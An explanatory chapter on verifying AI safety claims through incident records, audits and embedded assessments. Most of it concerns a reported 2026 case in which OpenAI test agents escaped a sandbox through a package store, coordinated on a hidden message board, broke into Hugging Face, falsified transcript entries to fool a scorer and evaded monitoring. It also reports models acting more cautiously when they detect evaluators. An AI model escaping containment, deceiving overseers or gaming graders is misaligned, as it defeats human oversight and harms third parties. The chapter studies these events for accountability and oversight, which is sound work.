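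Developers can also replay an old incident to see whether a new safeguard would have caught it. Business Today reports that OpenAI ran recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring, which raised an alert well before the point where the agents had entered the company's systems. However, OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the monitoring. The shop can run a fairer test by keeping a few past frauds secret from the engineers who build the next filter.

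### Waymo and the school buses

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, said it had fixed a fault in how its cars responded to school buses, and a school district had the records to check that claim. The cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then driven on before the bus had finished loading or unloading. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software in some cars classified them as being in the bus's way and needing to move.

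Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas has cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo's self-driving cars, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its video only after an incident in Georgia. Its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

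Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it, so some of the cars may not have had it yet. The next violation is stronger evidence because it happened on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

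On 10 December, Waymo filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the November update, which every affected car already had, so the recall itself changed nothing on the road. By mid-January, the district had confirmed 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. (Education Week (2026) gives 23.)

The district's video shows that violations continued after the fix, but it can't show how much the fix helped. Before the fix, the district counted about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the eight weeks from 18 November to mid-January would have brought 12 more, or seven or eight if schools were closed for three of those weeks. The district's count rose by five. If schools were closed for those three weeks, chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

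The district also doesn't know how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so an outsider would need the number of encounters for each group in the same city to compare them fairly.

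A violation on 12 January shows why the fix may have worked as intended without solving the problem. The preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

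Waymo's update corrected the cars' tendency to move out of a bus's way, and it couldn't protect against a wrong answer from a person. Waymo could truthfully say that it had fixed the defect while its cars still passed school buses. There had been a hint of this earlier. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, whereas the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. (Some violations may not have led to a citation.)

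The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. In the Austin district's count to mid-January, most happened before Waymo had finished, so NHTSA is presumably including later months, other cities or both.

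Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Schools have been open for roughly 20 weeks since then. Even at one violation every two weeks, the chance of none in that time would be less than one in 10,000. So if school districts are still checking their video as carefully as before, something has improved. It could be the software, the remote assistants' work, or where and when the cars drive, but the lack of citations isn't enough to tell which.

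## What incidents revealed about safeguards and records

The Austin school district could check Waymo's claims because it had its own cameras. In July 2026, OpenAI also needed another organisation's records to find out what its own agents had done. They had escaped from a sandbox where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had broken into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, investigated it, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

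### The isolation OpenAI relied on

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a piece of text called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do. It therefore ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, which left the sandbox as the main safeguard.

Each agent worked in its own isolated environment with restricted network traffic, but installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet, so the isolation depended on agents being able to use the store only to fetch packages. Many of the test environments also shared one login, and Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating.

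Agents used the store to leave notes for each other. They also used previously unknown flaws to make it forward their requests to the internet, where they found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this sandbox. It doesn't describe the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether the testers had attacked the package store or treated it as safe.

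### Who noticed what, and when

The break-in followed several warnings, which this timeline takes mostly from OpenAI's report:

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online. |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
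| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found that agents had administrator access. They took the store offline and rebuilt it. |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI reports no alert. |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access. |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began to stop the tests. |

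The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or what it meant. The monitoring had worked in June, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

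The rebuilt store shows how a repair can fix a finding without removing its cause. Staff removed the shared login and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators, but nobody had yet questioned the assumption that a service with internet access could safely sit inside the sandbox. The new store came online early on 6 July, and agents were on the internet again within 47 hours.

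According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the break-in through a language model that sorts its security alerts. The attack took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the alert for this attack took longer. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know whose model had attacked it.

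OpenAI then asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. (Its report dates this to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 16 July.) The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also come across the address of OpenAI's package store and the agents' outside storage account in its own investigation.

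OpenAI learned of the break-in nine days after it began, and only because the agents had also set off an alarm on OpenAI's own infrastructure. If they had left that infrastructure alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection.

Even on 19 July, staff responded slowly compared with how fast the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

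### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, according to its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline describes a single autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' transcripts, counted about 700 separate agents.

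The accounts also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat on the test by obtaining its solutions, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its technical report. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

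Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because it draws on the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have. OpenAI's blog post partly supports their explanation. The post names the search for solutions as a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had the right flag because they were thinking about the grader.

OpenAI's grader never made the check that the agents treated as a risk. This also casts some doubt on the benchmark's results. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, or at least 269 of the 898, can't be solved as intended. But OpenAI says only 198 tasks had never received a correct answer from any of its models. Either the estimate is too high, or models got credit for some 70 or more tasks that they can't have solved as intended.

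Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines of the intrusion differ by several hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that agents were running commands with full control of a third party's server from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first command on what appears to be the same server at 08:30, and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face was working from the logs of a sandbox that the agents had used, so OpenAI may have missed the first few hours.

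### Testing the records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that tends to miss agents that saw the message board and did nothing wrong, so its results are a poor basis for estimating how many joined in. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had been in contact with the main board, some of which they already had. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

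The board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so the investigators could use one to check the other for gaps. They picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They inferred that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because a transcript in the collection can be missing the part where the agent wrote a message.

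A sample of 100 messages can rule out a large gap in the data, but the percentages are rough. If 92 of the 100 are found, the 95% interval is about 85% to 96%. Even finding all 100 would be compatible with 3% missing. The sample also represents agents in proportion to how much they wrote, so it can't show whether the collection is missing agents that read the board without posting.

This check also couldn't reveal messages that agents had deleted from the board, because the investigators could only draw messages that were still there. They searched the transcripts for deletions instead, and found that agents had tried to delete messages but found no case where they had succeeded. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the servers hosting it, and the investigators had no transcripts of that takeover. They think it unlikely that anyone altered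 the board significantly, but can't rule it out.

Agents also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package store. Wijk and colleagues consider the estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully.

The transcripts had other gaps:

- They gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.
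- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its environment had reset and wiped the recent history.
- An unknown share of them appeared to end too early. Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

Missing times are a serious problem in an investigation like this one. To find out whether an agent attacked Hugging Face because another agent had asked it to, investigators have to know whether the request came before the attack.

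### False entries in the transcripts

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent trying to fool a human reader.

The true share is probably higher, because the automated search for false entries missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. More skilful falsification might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because they would then expect to see some cases between the crude experiments and a perfect forgery. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same imperfect search finding those intermediate cases.

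OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions and that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Yet the falsified entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different log, but OpenAI doesn't say that they do. This matters because OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on the record of what agents do.

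Records that the agents can't access are more useful than a hash chain against false entries like these. For example, the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced confirmed part of what was in the agents' files, regardless of what their transcripts contained.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people couldn't have read them in six days. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

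Some of the mistakes were serious. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

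Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have.

The results could also depend heavily on how investigators defined a category. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Percentages like these are much less certain than the number of messages on the board, which took little judgment to count.

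Safeguards hindered both investigations. Sol's filters against hacking caused problems until OpenAI switched them off for the team. Hugging Face had no such help when it tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models. Their safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. These false positives were unusually harmful, and a test on ordinary customers' requests would probably not reveal them.

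### What the investigators agreed not to examine

Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had published earlier, such as which models were involved and whether the agents concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior.

OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acknowledgement in the text, and they say it hadn't. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. They couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

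They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the wording may be gentler than it would have been from an investigator with a legal right of access.

The report's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the report contains no independent assessment of the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The investigators do say that the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

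OpenAI's own report has omissions too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it leaves out the exact instructions the agents received. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that agents should exploit only the intended flaw. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge how clearly the instructions ruled out attacks on other companies.

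### Other tests that reached real companies

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic announced its discovery after OpenAI's disclosure (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

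Anthropic apparently assumed, without checking, that somebody had set up the tests correctly. That is easier to check than OpenAI's assumption about its package store. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the test if the connection succeeds. This would catch many wrong settings, but it wouldn't have caught the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

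The dates also show that a company can go months without knowing about a serious failure. A developer that keeps transcripts of its tests can search them again whenever a competitor reports a new kind of incident.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its response in two posts and the technical report, all published in August 2026. It removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and required stronger isolation for risky code. It also added separate layers of network controls, so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to give agents internet access.

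The other large change is broader monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the monitors must now run on all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

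The pause rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff correctly identified the source of an alert and let the test continue. But an hour can still be too long. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal data began to leak three minutes after the agents uploaded a malicious file. To stop a similar attack in time, the new monitoring would have to detect the preparations. In OpenAI's replay of the incident, it raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, although the company knew what to look for when it ran the replay.

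OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. It calls these experiments preliminary and gives no sample sizes. More importantly, when OpenAI switches off a safeguard for a test, it has to rely on isolation and monitoring to contain that test.

These are mostly claims about design. Evidence that the new rules work in practice would include the number of serious alerts since August, how quickly staff responded to them and how often staff paused a test. OpenAI included none of these figures in its August accounts.

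### What a case report can and can't show

A single escape shows that agents in a given sandbox can reach the internet, even if they stayed inside in many earlier runs. A detailed report can also help testers identify the conditions under which the safeguards failed. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, although those 198 made up only 22% of the benchmark. Agents with more computing power for reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Testers can therefore give agents impossible tasks and plenty of time, then check whether they escape the sandbox.

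OpenAI's report can't show how often the sandbox stops agents that try to get out. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main board and 700 attacked Hugging Face. Many of the others may never have tried to get out, so they can't all be counted as successes for the sandbox. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many attempts the safeguards stopped, which incident reports rarely include. OpenAI's report mentions that its network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, but that agent then got past them by another route.

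Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of all failures. Hugging Face had the tools to notice the break-in and chose to disclose it, while a smaller company might not have noticed or disclosed it. OpenAI could provide some of the missing data by counting every attempt to leave its sandboxes over several months, including blocked attempts. People would also need to read a random sample of the runs in which its monitors found nothing, as the shop does with the emails its filter lets through.

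## Outside audits, certificates and legal duties

OpenAI's August accounts of the Hugging Face break-in described new rules for monitoring and isolation but gave no figures on how well staff follow them. An outside auditor could check this. Auditors review the test results, penetration test reports and logs that a company has collected, verify some of this evidence themselves, and tell others whether it supports the company's claim.

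### What an auditor does with the evidence

Suppose the shop's bank wants an audit of the claim that, from 1 March to 31 May, a person approved every refund above $50 before the money went out.

The auditor and the shop first agree on the criteria. An approval counts only if a current employee gave it before the payment and spent at least 20 seconds on the approval page. The auditor will call the safeguard ineffective unless she can show that fewer than 5% of refunds lacked a valid approval. They settle this before she sees the records because the shop could otherwise argue afterward that ten seconds was enough.

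The agent's log lists 1,200 refunds above $50. The auditor checks the log against the payment software's list to see whether any refunds are missing, then draws 60 at random. She has to draw them herself because the shop could pick only refunds with good approvals.

By the 3/n rule, 60 refunds without a lapse would put the failure rate below about 5%. She finds two lapses. One approval came eleven minutes after the payment, and another came from the account of an employee who had left in February. Two out of 60 is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%, so she can't yet conclude that the rate is below 5%. If another 120 refunds contain only one more lapse, the interval narrows to about 0.6% to 4.8%. (She should plan for this second sample in advance. An auditor who keeps sampling until the result looks good will pass too many bad safeguards.)

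The first lapse disproves the shop's claim that a person approved *every* refund. The larger sample shows that the safeguard usually worked.

She also repeats some of the shop's checks. She submits a $250 refund to a test copy, reruns 100 of the attack emails, and grades 50 old transcripts without seeing the shop's grades. She reads the exclusions in the penetration test report and asks for proof of each retest. She compares the log's fingerprint with the copy the bank received.

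At the end, she records every exception and gives one of four opinions:

- **Unqualified:** the evidence supports the claim in all important respects.
- **Qualified:** the evidence supports the claim except for stated problems.
- **Adverse:** the claim is wrong in important respects.
- **Disclaimer:** she couldn't get enough evidence to decide.

For the refund approvals, a qualified opinion that describes the three lapses seems right. If the shop had deleted its approval records for April, the auditor would probably have to give a disclaimer of opinion, even if nothing had gone wrong that month.

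### What a certificate covers

Most customers see the result of an audit only as a certificate or a logo on a website. American software companies usually get a SOC 2 report, which comes from an accounting firm. The software company describes its system and controls, and the accountants compare them with security criteria. The company can add criteria for availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, instead covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

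| Document | What the auditor examines | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether the controls have a suitable design | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether they have a suitable design and also worked | A period, often three to twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the organisation has a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews for AI | Normally three years, with yearly check-ups |

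Type 1 and Type 2 SOC 2 reports correspond to design effectiveness and operating effectiveness, respectively. The bank could read an accurate description of the shop's approval step in a Type 1 report dated 1 March and still learn nothing about the employee who later approved 200 refunds in ten minutes.

None of these documents certifies how a model behaves. They set no maximum rate of successful prompt injections, and an auditor can issue them without attacking the model. Suppose one of the shop's controls is "the security team runs attack tests before each release". A Type 2 auditor who finds test records for all five releases will report no exception, even if the agent failed all five tests, unless the control also requires the agent to pass before release.

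A report can also leave out important suppliers. The shop's SOC 2 report may cover its email and payment systems but exclude the company that runs the language model. The bank then needs a separate report from that company. Even a certified company can miss a basic flaw, as Paradox did with its forgotten test account.

The full Type 2 report is much more useful than the logo, because it lists each control, how the accountants tested it and any exceptions they found. The bank can use it to check whether the controls it cares about were tested.

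### How much an auditor needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, defines an audit of a leading AI developer as outside verification of the developer's safety and security claims and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep access to information that isn't public. The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how thorough each audit was.

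AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the outside tests that developers already commission. The auditor can largely work with models and documents that the company provides. Each higher level requires deeper access and stronger evidence. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and must be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. An auditor would therefore need to draw her own samples from the original records and check them against sources that the company doesn't control.

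Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain what an auditor loses if she can only send questions to a model and read the answers. They distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to her inputs | Find failures and estimate how often they occur on those inputs |
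| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Search for attacks more efficiently, study why a failure happens, and retrain the model to see whether it still has an ability it seemed to lack |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's own test results | Choose better tests and trace problems to their source |

The argument for white-box access is strongest for claims that something is absent, because this access makes the auditor's search more thorough, so finding nothing is better evidence. White-box access also reduces the work needed for some measurements. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures depend on the probability of a harmful answer, which an auditor with only a chat account would have to estimate by asking the same question many times.

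Documents and weights may still not be enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. At OpenAI, for example, interviews could quickly have revealed that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board, which an auditor might never have learned from the files.

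The model may also treat an auditor differently. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their reasoning that they have recognised the person. An auditor can reduce this problem by using transcripts of ordinary work as well as her own tests.

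Developers have reasons to limit access. Stolen weights would let a competitor or a hostile state run the model without its filters, and training methods are trade secrets. Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two external testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Some of these tests deliberately lower the safeguards, so each additional organisation that runs them needs a reliable sandbox.

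Casper and colleagues propose ways to reduce these risks. Auditors can run calculations on a model's internals through an interface that doesn't let them download the weights, or they can work on the company's premises and machines under a confidentiality agreement. Working on site addresses much of the concern about theft, but it doesn't help a company that wants to keep something secret from the auditor.

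### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

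The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

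The published reports were also less reassuring than they looked. A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps the tools were fair, but employers with bad results had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

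In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and three quarters of them were not routed correctly.

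Complaints were unlikely to work well here, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that an algorithm ranked them. The department could have checked employers at random, as the students did, but it would also have needed the power to find out which tools employers used. A law on AI safeguards would have the same weakness if it let developers decide which models it covers.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

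On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for such work, including time for a company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a test was badly designed.

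OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research and Transluce give their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
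|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Two public reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying models' internals | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
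| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A public report, after redaction, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

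OpenAI and METR also plan a broader assessment of monitoring but haven't agreed on its scope. Transluce expects to do a longer assessment in early 2027.

Apollo's assignment consists of four testable claims: training didn't reward subversion, demanding tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it in internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim will be the hardest to establish, because even 3,000 randomly chosen runs without an attempt would be compatible with a rate of one attempt per 1,000 runs.

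The assessors got some valuable rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's unredacted findings, so it will know about a serious problem found only in an unreleased model even though the public won't.

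Even so, outside assessors see less than employees do. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

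Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over the evidence that matters most when something has gone wrong. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three former safety employees, all of whom OpenAI fired, say the company is backing away from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI and aren't neutral, but the published terms support their main point.

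Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Different terms are reasonable when the four assessors have different jobs. The objection about OpenAI's final say is harder to answer, and Apollo seems to share it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think this could leave Apollo without a definitive answer.

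A narrow assessment can produce good evidence about a narrow claim, but it can mislead readers who take it as evidence for a broader one. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four reports are favorable, the public may still not know how often staff stop a test within the time that OpenAI's new rules allow.

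### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose a different kind of assessor, announcing a partnership in mid-September with Accenture, a large consulting firm whose evaluators are to have employee-like access. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Accenture could lose business if its evaluators embarrassed Anthropic, even if nobody at Anthropic pressured them.

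Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing power, equipment and desks, but it sees much less than an employee does. A company can therefore advertise either broad access or financial independence, and a reader of the final report needs to ask about both.

Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free computing power and early access to models, but it acknowledges that these encourage "a cordial relationship". It also discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its assessment mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, and a firm that helps to debug a training run isn't well placed to audit the result. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire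 turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Some ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. For example, since working on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI.

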